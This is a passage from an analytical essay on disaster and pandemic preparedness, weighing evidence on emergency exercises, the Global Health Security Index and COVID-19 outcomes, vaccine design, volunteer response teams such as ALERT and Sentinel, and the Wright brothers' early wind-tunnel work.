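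There is much less evidence on rehearsing for disasters, because few organisations meet the emergency they rehearsed. *A Conceptual Framework to Measure Systems’ Performance during Emergency Preparedness Exercises* notes that the United States had spent well over $20 billion on health security since 2002, but that there was little systematic data on which programmes worked.

Skryabina, Reedy and colleagues (2017), in *What is the value of health emergency preparedness exercises?*, reviewed 86 studies. Participants usually gained knowledge and confidence, and organisers often found gaps in their plans. Only a few studies looked at long-term effects on daily work or on the response to a real emergency.

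Later reviews found much the same. Pek, Quah and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Simulation in Full-Scale Exercises for Response to Disasters*, examined 20 studies of the most realistic kind of exercise, in which several organisations send out staff and vehicles to treat simulated casualties. Seven studies asked participants what they thought of the exercise. Fifteen measured learning, for example by checking whether staff sorted the casualties correctly. Only one followed the participants into a real event. (Three studies measured more than one of these things, so the numbers overlap.)

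That study involved 18 exercises over nine days in Colorado. The time ambulance crews took to enter the building, find the casualties and bring the first one to safety fell from 42 minutes to 12. Six months later there was a shooting at a local school, and the researchers recorded how the responders performed and which patients survived. Nobody can say how the responders would have done without the exercises.

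Many other evaluations rely on questionnaires, according to *Systematic review on the current state of disaster preparation Simulation Exercises (SimEx)* (Mahdi, Jafri and colleagues, 2023). Confidence is easy to measure, but it is a poor substitute for performance because even an exercise that is too easy can raise it. In *Using exercises to improve public health preparedness*, participants rated their exercises lowest for identifying key gaps, which is one of the main reasons to hold them. The most recent review, *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises* (Chambers, Khan and colleagues, 2025), still describes the effect of exercises on real emergencies as an underdeveloped area of research.

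One of the most informative cases comes from Manchester, where health services held two exercises for a mass-casualty attack in March 2017. Exercise Elsa was a tabletop exercise attended mainly by commanders. Exercise Socrates ran in real time, and hospitals had to sort and plan care for 187 simulated casualties from a bombing and shooting at the airport. On 22 May a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena, and another 116 needed medical treatment.

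Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020), in *The role of emergency preparedness exercises*, surveyed 86 health workers, nearly all in Manchester, who had responded to terrorist attacks. Thirty-six had taken part in an exercise and 50 had not. The two groups gave similar answers on 17 of 18 measures, including how well they had performed, how clear their roles were, and how well their organisation had coordinated and communicated. They differed only on how well their own training had prepared them, which the exercise group rated 3.61 on average and the others 3.06.

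I think Skryabina and colleagues overstate the case when they call this strong objective evidence that the exercises improved the response. The survey recorded people's opinions of themselves, and several of the researchers worked for Public Health England, which had helped with the exercises. The similar scores don't show that the exercises failed, either. Everyone followed the same plan that night, and some staff who had missed the exercises said they relied on colleagues who had attended. If the benefits spread this way, comparing the two groups would understate them.

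The interviews are more useful than the scores because they describe specific decisions. One clinician learned in the exercise to keep operating-theatre space free for head injuries, and said this changed which patients went to surgery first.

### Fighter pilots and war games

Armed forces have used rehearsal for longer than hospitals have, and their best-known success is the US Navy Fighter Weapons School, or Topgun. Between 1965 and 1968, Navy crews over Vietnam shot down about 2.4 enemy aircraft for each one they lost in air combat. A Navy review found faults in the missiles, their maintenance and the crews' training. The school opened in 1969, and its instructors flew small, agile aircraft against the students to imitate North Vietnamese MiGs. When regular air combat resumed in 1972 after a long pause in the bombing, the Navy's ratio rose to about 12.5 to 1. The Air Force, which had no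 such school, stayed at around 2 to 1.

The Air Force is an imperfect comparison group because the two services flew different routes, met different mixes of enemy aircraft and used different missiles. The Navy had improved its missiles after the same review, and radar controllers on a ship offshore warned its crews of approaching MiGs. The Air Force's results improved later in 1972, after it set up a better warning system, so information probably mattered as well as practice. The ratio is also unstable because so few aircraft were lost. A score of 25 to 2 gives 12.5 to 1, and two more losses would halve it.

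Topgun's instructors also knew what to imitate. The school was rehearsing for an enemy that Americans had already fought, and the United States had secretly obtained and test-flown some MiGs.

Between the world wars, students at the US Naval War College in Rhode Island fought imaginary battles against Japan with model ships on a game floor. Admiral Chester Nimitz, a former student who commanded the Pacific Fleet in World War II, later said the games had covered so much that nothing in the war came as a surprise except the kamikaze attacks.

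Historians have good reason to doubt this. The attack on Pearl Harbor surprised the fleet. American officers also badly underestimated Japan's torpedoes and its skill at fighting at night, and lost ships around Guadalcanal in 1942 as a result. The games concentrated on battles between fleets and did little to show how much damage submarines would do to Japanese merchant shipping. And officers who play hundreds of games will eventually play one that resembles what happens, but, as with the conflicting military forecasts of the 1990s, they won't know beforehand which one it is.

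The games seem to have been more valuable for lessons about the Navy's own fleet, which officers could learn without predicting how the war would start. In the games, a fleet that hurried straight across the Pacific kept arriving damaged and short of fuel, with nowhere to make repairs. This helped persuade planners to advance more slowly and capture bases on the way. Games in the 1920s also suggested that a carrier's strength depended on how many aircraft it could launch at once. Joseph Reeves, who had taught at the college, then took command of the Navy's carrier aircraft and pushed the crew of its first carrier to operate many more of them.

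### How an exercise improves a response

An exercise can reveal that a plan won't work. For example, two departments may be counting on the same lift, and nobody notices until both ask for it. In Manchester, a new plan set in advance how many casualties each hospital would take, and some staff doubted they could cope with their share. Exercise Socrates showed that they probably could. It also exposed small problems with the blood supply, which the hospital fixed before the bombing.

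Rehearsal also lets people practise their roles. One Manchester worker panicked for the first couple of minutes after the attack, then found the card listing their tasks and began working through it as in training. The card was much easier to use for someone who had used it before.

Exercises also introduce people who will have to rely on each other. Staff in large hospitals may never meet colleagues from other departments, and several in Manchester were reassured when they recognised people from the exercise. That familiarity can make people quicker to accept a request without checking it.

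Finally, an exercise can settle some decisions ahead of time. Because the Manchester plan had fixed each hospital's share, ambulance controllers didn't have to phone around to ask who had room. Calling ten hospitals for three minutes each would have taken half an hour. One interviewee said officials would probably not have used the plan, which was still in development, if Socrates hadn't given them confidence in it.

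Socrates used the Emergo Train System, in which staff move symbols for patients and resources instead of treating actors. *Benefits of low-fidelity simulations like Emergo Train System (ETS)* (Ratwatte, Skryabina and colleagues, 2025) found that such simulations can give many of the same learning benefits as full-scale exercises at much lower cost. Talking alone may be less effective, since 86% of Socrates participants said the exercise had made a difference to their response, compared with 38% of those at Elsa. But Elsa was mainly for commanders, who had different jobs on the night, and only 13 of its participants answered.

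### How exercises fail

An exercise can't test a problem that its organisers have left out, whether because they didn't think of it or because it would embarrass someone. According to two Japanese officers, Fuchida and Okumiya, the Japanese navy rehearsed its 1942 attack on Midway with a war game in which American bombers sank two Japanese carriers. The admiral in charge overruled the umpire and reduced the number of hits so that only one carrier sank, and that carrier reappeared in a later part of the game. Japan lost four carriers in the real battle. Organisers sometimes have a fair reason to undo a result, such as letting everyone else finish practising, but they then need to deal separately with whatever went wrong.

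Chambers and colleagues report that when important groups are missing from an exercise, the other participants make wrong assumptions about what those groups can do. They also advise organisers to choose one main aim, since an exercise meant to teach staff may not be demanding enough to test them. They recommend narrow questions with a deadline, such as whether to close the schools now, because a general discussion lets participants avoid the difficult choice.

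Even a good exercise does little if nobody acts on its lessons. Skryabina and colleagues note that the same lessons recur in exercises and real incidents, which suggests that organisations often record them without making changes. Eleven of the 20 studies in Pek and colleagues' review didn't mention any discussion with participants afterwards.

The public inquiry into the Manchester bombing found that fire crews took more than two hours to reach the arena. The police officer who was supposed to coordinate the first response had too much to do and was hard to reach, a weakness that earlier exercises had exposed. The police had not fixed this problem, which involved several organisations, even though they had had longer than the two months in which the hospitals fixed their blood supply.

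The benefits may also wear off. Many of the hospital staff said it helped that the exercise was fresh in their minds, and the worker with the task card wasn't sure things would have gone as well six months later. English hospitals must hold a major live exercise only every three years. At that interval, an attack that is equally likely at any time would come a year and a half after the last exercise on average, so the two-month gap in Manchester was lucky. Some skills may last longer. In *Effects of Resuscitation and Simulation Team Training on the Outcome of Neonates*, better outcomes for newborns in northern Italy seemed to persist through a year without training, but the study covered only 61 babies.

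### Plans that only reassure

The American sociologist Lee Clarke argued in *Mission Improbable* (1999) that organisations sometimes write plans mainly to convince the public, regulators and themselves that they have a danger under control. He called these plans "fantasy documents" and thought they were most common where nobody had enough knowledge or experience to write a real plan. Planners then make the unfamiliar danger look manageable by comparing it to a familiar one. For instance, American officials who planned to empty cities before a nuclear war pointed to successful evacuations before hurricanes.

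Another of his examples was the oil industry's plan for Prince William Sound in Alaska, which described how crews would handle a spill of 200,000 barrels. In 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled roughly 250,000. The barge meant to carry the clean-up equipment was out of service and had been unloaded, so it arrived many hours later than planned.

Clarke chose his cases to illustrate an argument, so they don't show what share of plans are like this. A plan can also reassure people and work. Before March 2017, an outsider could easily have taken the Manchester casualty plan for a fantasy document, because it was new and assigned hospitals numbers of patients that some of their own staff thought too high. The exercise could have shown that the staff were right, and the planners would then have had to change the numbers.

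Clarke's criticism also makes it harder to rely on the questionnaires that dominate the research on exercises. Participants could leave feeling better prepared because they have a good plan or merely a comforting one. Checking the equipment is more informative. For example, a port authority could ask the crew, without warning, to load the barge and leave harbour within the time given in the plan.

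## COVID-19 as a test of preparedness

The COVID-19 pandemic confronted nearly every government with the same emergency weeks after researchers had scored how well prepared each one was. In October 2019, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit published the first Global Health Security Index, which rates 195 countries from 0 to 100. The United States came first with 83.5 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9, according to CIDRAP's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index notes wide readiness gaps*. The average was just over 40. By the end of 2020, the United States and the United Kingdom had each recorded more than 1,000 COVID-19 deaths per million people, while South Korea, which ranked ninth, had recorded fewer than 20.

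### Whether better-prepared countries had fewer deaths

The index is based on 140 questions about each country, answered from public documents, so it mostly recorded whether a country had a plan, a laboratory or a law. It contained much less evidence that these would work. NTI's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index Finds No Country Is Prepared for Epidemics* (2019) reports that fewer than 5% of countries could show that they required a yearly test of their emergency operations centres. NTI's *Risky Business*, which defends the American score, concedes that the index left out how individual states carried out testing and reported the results.

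In the first half of 2020, countries with higher preparedness scores tended to have slightly more deaths per million people, the opposite of what one would expect. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* reports a correlation of 0.31, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, followed the larger European Union countries and the UK for longer. Among these countries, the correlation started at 0.52, had disappeared by the end of 2020, and was −0.55 by July 2021, meaning that countries with higher scores now had fewer deaths. Markovic, Salom and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, attribute the early result largely to misclassified deaths, older populations and the earlier arrival of the epidemic in highly ranked countries.

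In *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (*The Lancet*, 2022), Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues compared 177 countries and territories more carefully. They estimated how many people in each had caught the virus by September 2021 and what share of those infected had died. They adjusted the infection rates for season, altitude, income and crowding, and the death rates among the infected for age, body weight, smoking and several other factors. Neither the Global Health Security Index nor a similar assessment by the World Health Organization (WHO) was meaningfully associated with either rate.

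Countries where more people said that most people can be trusted had fewer COVID-19 infections. If trust caused the difference, raising trust between people to at least Denmark's level in every country would have prevented about 40% of the world's infections. Doing the same for trust in government would have prevented about 13%. But distrust between people often goes with inequality and corruption, which may explain the link instead. Trust had no clear link with the share of infected people who died, and about 60% of the variation in infection rates remained unexplained.

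Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, reached a different answer for 183 countries. They used excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number normally expected, because many COVID-19 deaths never appear in official counts. They divided each country's excess deaths by the number it would have had with American COVID-19 death rates at every age. For example, take an old country and a young one with 10 million people each, where American rates would produce 30,000 deaths in the old country and 6,000 in the young one. If the old country has 30,000 excess deaths, its ratio is 1. If the young country has 12,000, its ratio is 2, although far fewer of its people died.

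The index had a weak correlation of 0.11 with excess deaths before adjustment for age, and a correlation of −0.39 after it. Among countries with similar incomes, each extra 5 points on the index was associated with a ratio 0.21 lower. The world average ratio was 1.79.

### Why the two studies differ

Bollyky and colleagues corrected for age and under-reporting, as did Ledesma and colleagues. Both teams used estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research institute in Seattle.

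One real difference between the studies is the outcome they examined. A country's death rate is its infection rate multiplied by the share of infected people who die. If a well-prepared country has a 10% lower infection rate and its infected people are 10% less likely to die, its death rate is 19% lower (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). Preparedness could therefore have a detectable association with deaths even if its associations with infections and with the share of infected people who die are each too weak to detect. Excess deaths also include people who died because hospitals had no room for them, and good preparation might prevent such deaths.

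Ledesma and colleagues also adjusted for far fewer factors than Bollyky and colleagues, using only age and income in their main analysis. Adjusting for more factors can remove a false association, but it can also hide a real one if preparation works partly through those factors. Even with fewer adjustments, there is some doubt about the association. Ledesma and colleagues tested 57 measures, so they set the cutoff for statistical significance at 0.0009 to allow for chance findings. The overall index score had a p-value of 0.0015 after the adjustment for income, which misses that cutoff, although the reported confidence interval excludes zero.

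The main doubt is about the death estimates, which researchers have to model because many low-scoring countries don't register most deaths. For countries that score below 40, the Seattle institute's estimates are generally two to three times as high as WHO's. When Ledesma and colleagues repeated their analysis with estimates from WHO or *The Economist*, the association disappeared. They suspect that those estimates rely too heavily on reported deaths. This is plausible, since a study of bodies in Zambia found about ten times as many COVID-19 deaths as the official count. But the researchers also had some interest in the answer, since three of the eight worked for NTI and another had helped to launch the index.

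Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024) later adjusted for how complete each country's data were in *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*. After this adjustment, a 10% higher index was associated with an age-adjusted death rate about 16% lower after 100 days and 10% lower after 300 days, though the 300-day result is barely distinguishable from no difference.

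Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, avoided modelled deaths by studying only the 59 countries with complete monthly records. Countries with higher scores had lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021, but the association was weaker among advanced economies alone and among emerging economies alone. The index may therefore measure the general advantages of being a rich, well-run country more than any preparation for a pandemic.

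The index's "risk environment" category, which covers political stability, effective government, inequality and infrastructure, fits this explanation well. It was the only category that Ledesma and colleagues could still link to fewer deaths with all three sets of estimates. In Jang and colleagues' analysis for 2021, only this category and early detection predicted lower mortality. The United States had the top overall score but came only 19th in this category, and it did worse on age-adjusted excess deaths than 40 of the 57 high-income countries in Ledesma and colleagues' study.

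Geography also affects the comparison. Among countries that aren't islands, those with higher preparedness scores tended to have fewer excess deaths, but this wasn't true among islands. Many small islands have few laboratories and score badly, yet they could keep the virus out by closing their borders.

The index also scores countries on whether they exercise their response plans, and Ledesma and colleagues found no clear association between those scores and deaths. This is weak evidence against rehearsal, because few countries could show that they had done much of it, and a yes-or-no score doesn't distinguish an exercise that changed something from one that didn't. The other scores have the same problem, so the experience of particular countries is better evidence of what each kind of preparation did.

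### South Korea and Taiwan after earlier epidemics

In May 2015 a South Korean businessman came home from the Middle East with MERS, a coronavirus disease that has killed about a third of its known patients. He visited several hospitals before anyone diagnosed him. The outbreak infected 186 people and killed 38. One patient infected about 80 others at a crowded hospital in Seoul. The government refused for more than two weeks to name the hospitals with cases.

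South Korea then changed its laws to let health officials trace patients' movements through card payments and phone records, and to let regulators approve a new diagnostic test within days during an emergency. On 27 January 2020, when the country had four known COVID-19 cases, officials called more than 20 medical companies to a meeting at Seoul's main railway station and asked them to develop tests. The regulator approved the first test on 4 February. A large outbreak began in the city of Daegu two weeks later, and by the end of the month South Korea was testing more than 10,000 people a day.

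The United States had excellent laboratories but could not use them quickly. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sent out a faulty test in early February, and federal rules kept most other laboratories from using their own tests until the end of the month. If infections doubled every 3.5 days, as in the earlier calculation about delay, and nothing else slowed the spread, three and a half weeks without enough tests would allow seven doublings, or 128 times as many infections.

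Taiwan learned from an outbreak of SARS, another coronavirus disease, which killed dozens of people there in 2003. The authorities sealed a Taipei hospital with about a thousand people inside. Taiwan later built a national command centre for epidemics and gave it clear powers. On 31 December 2019, the day China told WHO about a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan, Taiwanese officials began boarding planes from the city to check passengers. In late January they linked health insurance records to travel records, so a doctor could see where a patient had been. By the end of 2020, Taiwan had recorded only seven COVID-19 deaths.

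Both places had geographical advantages as well as experience. Taiwan is an island, and South Korea is almost one, because nobody can freely cross its only land border. New Zealand had little experience of SARS, with one probable case and no deaths, yet it had recorded only 25 COVID-19 deaths by the end of 2020. Its pandemic plan was for influenza, and in March 2020 officials dropped much of it and closed the border. This suggests that distance and quick decisions could make up for a lack of experience.

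Canada is a contrasting case. SARS killed 44 people there in 2003, most of them in or near Toronto, and a public inquiry set out the lessons. The province of Ontario bought about 55 million protective masks, but by 2017 most had expired and the province had begun destroying them without replacing the stockpile. By the end of 2020, Canada had recorded roughly 400 COVID-19 deaths per million people, more than 20 times South Korea's rate. Canada has a long border with the United States, and its epidemic began later than South Korea's, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of letting preparations lapse. Still, part of Ontario's preparation depended on supplies that had to be replaced, while South Korea and Taiwan had put their lessons into laws and institutions that still worked in 2020.

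Experience was also less useful once the problem changed. Taiwan had vaccinated very few people when it had a serious outbreak in May 2021. By the end of 2022 it had recorded about 15,000 deaths, nearly all of them that year. Knowing how to keep a virus out had given Taiwan time, but many of its oldest residents were still unvaccinated when a more contagious variant arrived.

### What South Korea and Britain rehearsed

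On 17 December 2019, about two dozen South Korean disease experts held a tabletop exercise in which a family fell ill with pneumonia after a trip to China, where doctors had reported an unidentified disease. Reuters reported in March 2020 that the team had worked out a procedure for identifying an unknown coronavirus and finding its source. When the first real patient arrived on 20 January, officials used what the team had prepared.

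Lee Sang-won, who helped to lead the exercise, told Reuters that the timing was luck but that the work had saved a lot of time. The choice of virus was based more on experience. Lee said South Korea had coped fairly well with influenza, and the experts were more worried about a new coronavirus. Like the Manchester interviews, his view of the benefit is a participant's opinion, and nobody knows how much later the test would have been ready without the exercise. But the exercise gave the team a laboratory method, which is more useful than a general lesson about coordination.

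Britain's best-known exercise, Exercise Cygnus, was much larger. Over three days in October 2016, more than 900 people from national and local government, the health service and the emergency services practised for an influenza pandemic that could kill hundreds of thousands of people. The official report concluded that Britain's plans and resources were insufficient for a severe pandemic, and that social care in particular would struggle.

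The government was slow to deal with these weaknesses. By its own count in June 2020, it had completed only eight of the report's 22 recommendations. Officials had moved staff from pandemic planning to preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal. But Cygnus did lead to a draft law for an influenza pandemic, which ministers used as a starting point for the emergency legislation that Parliament passed in March 2020.

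Exercise Cygnus began in the seventh week of an imaginary pandemic, when the virus was already widespread. This tested hospitals and mortuaries well, but participants couldn't practise stopping an outbreak while it was small. They didn't have to decide how to expand testing, trace contacts, or close schools and businesses for months. South Korea's exercise covered the early weeks that Cygnus skipped.

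Yet British officials had also rehearsed for a coronavirus. In February 2016 they held a smaller exercise called Alice, about travellers bringing MERS to England. Participants asked for a paper on South Korea's outbreak and for options on quarantine and home isolation. The government did little to build a system for large-scale quarantine and isolation. The two countries therefore differed more in what they built afterwards than in whether they had imagined a coronavirus.

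The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, led by the retired judge Heather Hallett, published its first report in July 2024. The report criticised a confusing network of committees, advisers who rarely challenged one another, and the failure to act on lessons from exercises. Its ten recommendations included a national pandemic exercise at least every three years, with published findings, and a new independent body to check on preparations. Publishing the findings would make neglect harder to hide, but it wouldn't force ministers to fund improvements.

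### A forecast of the wrong virus

The Inquiry also concluded that the United Kingdom had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The government's 2017 risk register gave pandemic influenza the highest impact rating and estimated that it could kill between 20,000 and 750,000 people. The register had a separate category for other new infectious diseases, and estimated that such a disease might kill up to 100. COVID-19 had contributed to more than 230,000 British deaths by the end of 2023, which is within the range for influenza but more than 2,000 times the upper estimate for its own category.

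It was sensible to worry about influenza, because it had caused four pandemics since 1918, while SARS and MERS had caused no large outbreaks in Britain. On the four questions inside foresight, officials were right that a pandemic would happen and had a reasonable idea of how many people one might kill, but they were wrong about its form and about which response would work.

Britain's main influenza strategy, published in 2011, assumed that nobody could stop a new virus from spreading. It concentrated on treating patients, keeping services running and eventually vaccinating people. That made sense for influenza, because Britain had stockpiled antiviral drugs and could expect a vaccine within months. The plans for other new diseases were based on SARS and MERS, which spread mainly from people who were visibly ill, often in hospitals. A health service could hope to contain such a disease by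 finding and isolating a small number of patients.

COVID-19 fitted neither plan. Johansson and colleagues (2021) estimated in *JAMA Network Open* that 59% of transmission came from people who had not yet developed symptoms or never did. Suppose each infected person would normally infect 2.5 others, and doctors perfectly isolate every patient at the first symptom. If only 10% of transmission happens without symptoms, each case leads to 0.25 new ones and the outbreak dies out, but at 59% each case leads to about 1.5 new ones and the outbreak keeps growing.

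Contact tracers can still stop such an outbreak by finding infected people before they fall ill, as South Korea and Taiwan tried to do. But that requires many tests and tracers, and Britain had prepared for only a few patients. On 12 March 2020 it stopped trying to trace every case. Until mid-April, English hospitals could discharge patients without symptoms to care homes untested.

In October 2019 the Johns Hopkins center that helped produce the index held an exercise in New York, Event 201, with a scenario closer to COVID-19. Its invented coronavirus passed from bats to pigs to people, spread easily from those with mild symptoms, and killed 65 million people in 18 months. The organisers got the type of virus right about two months before doctors noticed the first cases. But the exercise came too late to change a national stockpile, and most of the participants came from business, international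 organisations and public health rather than from the offices that would order tests. As with the naval war games, one good match doesn't show that organisers can usually pick the right scenario.

A testing system that could expand quickly, or a supply of protective clothing suited to several kinds of virus, would have helped Britain even if nobody knew which virus was coming. Stocking gowns, for example, requires only a very general forecast, but the national stockpile for influenza contained none, although in June 2019 government advisers had recommended adding them.

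### How earlier research shortened vaccine design

Vaccines are the best case for building tools in advance. A coronavirus enters human cells using a protein called the spike, which changes shape in the process. A vaccine works better if it shows the immune system the spike's original shape. In 2017, scientists at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and two other institutions published a way to hold the spike of the MERS coronavirus in that shape by replacing two of its building blocks with a stiffer one.

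The other tool was messenger RNA (mRNA), which gives cells instructions for making a protein. With an mRNA vaccine, a manufacturer doesn't have to grow a virus or produce its protein in a factory, and can change the target by changing the instructions. The American company Moderna had already been working with the NIH on a MERS vaccine. Once scientists had the new virus's genetic sequence, they could make the same two changes to its spike and encode the altered spike in a type of vaccine they already knew how to make.

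| Date in 2020 | Step towards Moderna's vaccine |
|---|---|
| 11 January | Scientists publish the virus's genetic sequence |
| 13 January | Moderna and the NIH settle on the vaccine's design |
| 16 March | The first volunteer receives a dose |
| 27 July | The large trial of effectiveness begins |
| 18 December | American regulators authorise emergency use |

The vaccine's design took two days, and the first volunteer received a dose 63 days after that. Another 277 days passed before authorisation, so trials and manufacturing took most of the time. Earlier research could not replace the large trial, because nobody knew whether the vaccine would protect people. Governments shortened the later stages by paying for factories before the trial results were available, and the high rate of infection helped the trials produce results quickly.

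Saving time at the start was still very valuable. If designing the vaccine had taken three months longer and everything else had gone as it did, American vaccinations would have begun in March 2021 instead of December 2020. About 3,000 Americans a day were dying of COVID-19 in January 2021. Early doses were scarce, so a three-month delay would not have caused all of those deaths, but it would have left nursing homes unprotected through the worst of the winter.

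Estimates of how many deaths COVID-19 vaccines prevented vary widely. Watson and colleagues (2022), in *The Lancet Infectious Diseases*, estimated 14.4 million worldwide in the vaccines' first year. Ioannidis and colleagues (2025), in *JAMA Health Forum*, estimated about 2.5 million for 2020 to 2024, assuming a lower risk of death and less protection from vaccination. Even the lower estimate is a very large benefit from tools that scientists had mostly developed before the virus appeared.

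Forecasters can claim part of the credit. After SARS in 2002 and MERS in 2012, scientists reasoned that another deadly coronavirus might pass from animals to people. Barney Graham, who helped to lead the NIH work, wanted researchers to develop a vaccine method for at least one virus in each dangerous family, so that they could adapt it to others in that family. In 2018 WHO's list of research priorities included MERS, SARS and "Disease X", its name for a disease that nobody had yet identified. That year, researchers at Oxford began testing a MERS vaccine in people, and they later used the same carrier virus for the Oxford–AstraZeneca vaccine.

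But nobody had to predict the pandemic's date, its animal source or its spread by people without symptoms. The MERS research relied on little more than the expectation that something like SARS or MERS could happen again, which two outbreaks had made fairly obvious. Much of the mRNA research required even less foresight about pandemics. Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman, whose work in 2005 made the method practical, had medical treatments as well as vaccines in mind, and Moderna began mainly as a drug company. But the American defence research agency DARPA funded mRNA work from 2013 partly as a defence against unknown diseases, so it had foreseen that vaccine makers would need to change targets quickly.

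Scientists were also somewhat lucky that the pandemic was caused by a coronavirus. If it had come from a family of viruses they had studied less, they would still have had mRNA, but they might have spent months looking for the right protein and shape.

### A volunteer team and its successors

In *Hinges and crises*, Kulveit and Leech argue for faster decisions, drawing on their work on Epidemic Forecasting, a volunteer project that combined research with policy advice. The series *Learning from crisis* recounts that Kulveit left his AI safety research for a year to work on the pandemic. In one study, published in *Science*, he and others compared the effects of government measures, such as closing schools and limiting gatherings, in 41 countries.

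In *Case for emergency response teams*, Kulveit and Leech (2022) report that people associated with the project advised legislators and international bodies, and that its research reached millions of people. These are their own claims, and the advice may not have improved any decisions. Their account of what went wrong is probably more reliable, since they had little reason to exaggerate it.

The team was most often short of project managers, particularly ones who also understood research. Kulveit and Leech thought the project worked at all only because its core members already knew each other from a research programme at Oxford and an association in the Czech Republic. Even so, while the epidemic was growing, the members had to sort out differences in how they managed people, how they communicated and how much time each would commit. Kulveit and Leech concluded that the team could have been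 much more effective if it had trained together beforehand. Hospital staff in Manchester made a similar point about recognising colleagues from an exercise.

They therefore proposed a reserve team called ALERT, the Active Longtermist Emergency Response Team. A permanent team seemed impractical because the best people would not want to sit waiting for an emergency. Instead, 30 to 50 reservists would keep their usual jobs and promise to join within two days, with at least a 90% chance of being able to do so. They would include scientists, lawyers, managers and people who knew how to deal with the press. Once a year they would spend one to two weeks together on a war game or a small real problem. A legal organisation with money in the bank and the power to hire would already exist, and someone would watch for emergencies.

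The 90% promise still leaves a large chance that a team will lack someone it needs. Suppose a response needs five people with different skills, and the team has one of each. If their availability is independent, the chance that all five can come is 0.9^5, or about 59%. With two people for each role, the chance of filling every role rises to about 95%, which supports Kulveit and Leech's demand for a surplus of managers. In a pandemic, however, availability isn't independent, because many people will fall ill or have children at home at the same time.

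The proposal is also unclear about when to call the team. At one point the watcher is to act at a "relatively low" threshold of risk, but elsewhere the bar for activation is high. A low threshold would give the team more practice and time, but employers might not release staff after repeated false alarms. A high threshold would protect the reservists' jobs, but the team might arrive after the government had made its main choices. Kulveit and Leech did exclude ordinary natural disasters, which experienced relief organisations already handle.

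By October 2022 ALERT had some initial funding, a board and 50 candidate reservists, and was choosing a director. It faded before responding to a major crisis. The forecaster Nuño Sempere took up the idea and raised money for it through the funding website Manifund. In Manifund's *ALERT := Active Longtermist Emergency Response Team*, he blames the failure of earlier attempts on execution and the ordinary disruptions of life, since the idea already had a detailed plan. He thought waiting for a large budget had been a mistake, so he began with a few forecasters and volunteers. In the terms of Kulveit and Leech's diagnosis, ALERT lacked someone to run it.

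Sempere's version became Sentinel, which has a group of forecasters and a group of responders. The forecasters search the news for signs of a large catastrophe and publish a weekly summary. If they think the danger is high enough, they alert the responders, who are meant to warn the right organisations or do the work themselves if nobody else will. By August 2024, Sentinel had four forecasters and about ten responders.

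The pairing is meant to keep warnings from going unanswered. Joel Becker, one of the donors, wrote on Manifund that he was seriously worried ALERT would raise the alarm and nobody would respond, and that he liked the idea of combining monitoring, warnings and response in one organisation. Forecasters who work with responders can also learn which warnings the responders are able to use.

Sentinel's forecasting has so far developed faster than its response. Sempere wrote in a progress report that the forecasters were doing very well, while the responders had competent members and had done a trial run during Iran's attacks on Israel. He was much more confident that Sentinel could detect a Chinese invasion of Taiwan days or weeks ahead than that it could do anything about it. That example is extreme because almost no private group could affect a war between states. Neither the forecasters nor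 the responders had yet faced a catastrophe.

Private volunteers can sometimes achieve more when the task is smaller. In January 2021 California had no good public list of places with vaccine, so a group called VaccinateCA began phoning pharmacies and hospitals to ask whether they had any, and posted the answers on a website. The volunteers hadn't trained together for an emergency or forecast a shortage of information. They needed phones, software skills and a question that a pharmacist could answer in a minute. Epidemic Forecasting had a harder job because its members had to agree on models, manage research and persuade governments, so their lack of joint training probably mattered more.

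## How earlier technologies were made safer

Scientists designed a COVID-19 vaccine in two days, but they needed a large trial to find out whether it worked. Developers of earlier technologies also had to learn some things by trial, and a failed trial could kill the people running it or many others. The histories of the aeroplane, nuclear weapons, genetic engineering and the year 2000 computer problem show how much developers worked out beforehand and what protected them while they learned the rest.

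### The Wright brothers' wind tunnel

Wilbur and Orville Wright knew from the start that flying could kill them. The German glider pilot Otto Lilienthal died after a crash in 1896, and the news revived their childhood interest in flight. In *The Early History of the Airplane*, the brothers estimate that Lilienthal had spent only about five hours in the air in five years. They thought nobody had learned to balance a flying machine because nobody had practised enough. They planned to fly a glider as a kite, with one of them on board and a rope holding it against a steady wind, so that they could practise for hours close to the ground.

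The Wright brothers used published tables to calculate how large their gliders' wings should be. They calculated that their 1900 glider would carry a man in a wind of 21 miles an hour with its wings tilted up by three degrees, but it needed about 25 miles an hour and a tilt of nearly 20 degrees. They got about two minutes of practice that year. In 1901 they nearly doubled the wing area, but the new glider produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated.

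Engineers calculated lift by multiplying four numbers: the wing's area, the square of the wind speed, a coefficient for the wing's shape and tilt, and a constant for air pressure. They had used 0.005 for the constant since the eighteenth century, when John Smeaton worked it out for windmills. NASA gives the modern value as 0.00326, which reduces the predicted lift by about a third. The Wright brothers also estimated that their wind gauge read nearly 15% too high. Because the speed is squared, correcting that error lowers the prediction by about another quarter, to roughly half the original figure. Interference between the upper and lower wings may explain some of the remaining gap between predicted and measured lift.

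At first the brothers suspected Lilienthal's tables, which supplied the coefficient for the wing. *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute* (Wright, 1901) describes a test in which they mounted a curved surface and a flat plate on a bicycle wheel. According to the tables, the two should have balanced with the curved surface tilted at 5 degrees, but it took 18. The bicycle wheel was too crude to measure accurately, so they built a wind tunnel from an old grinder and scraps of wood. *Kitty Hawk in a Box* recounts that by December they had concluded that Lilienthal's tables were largely right and Smeaton's constant was badly wrong.

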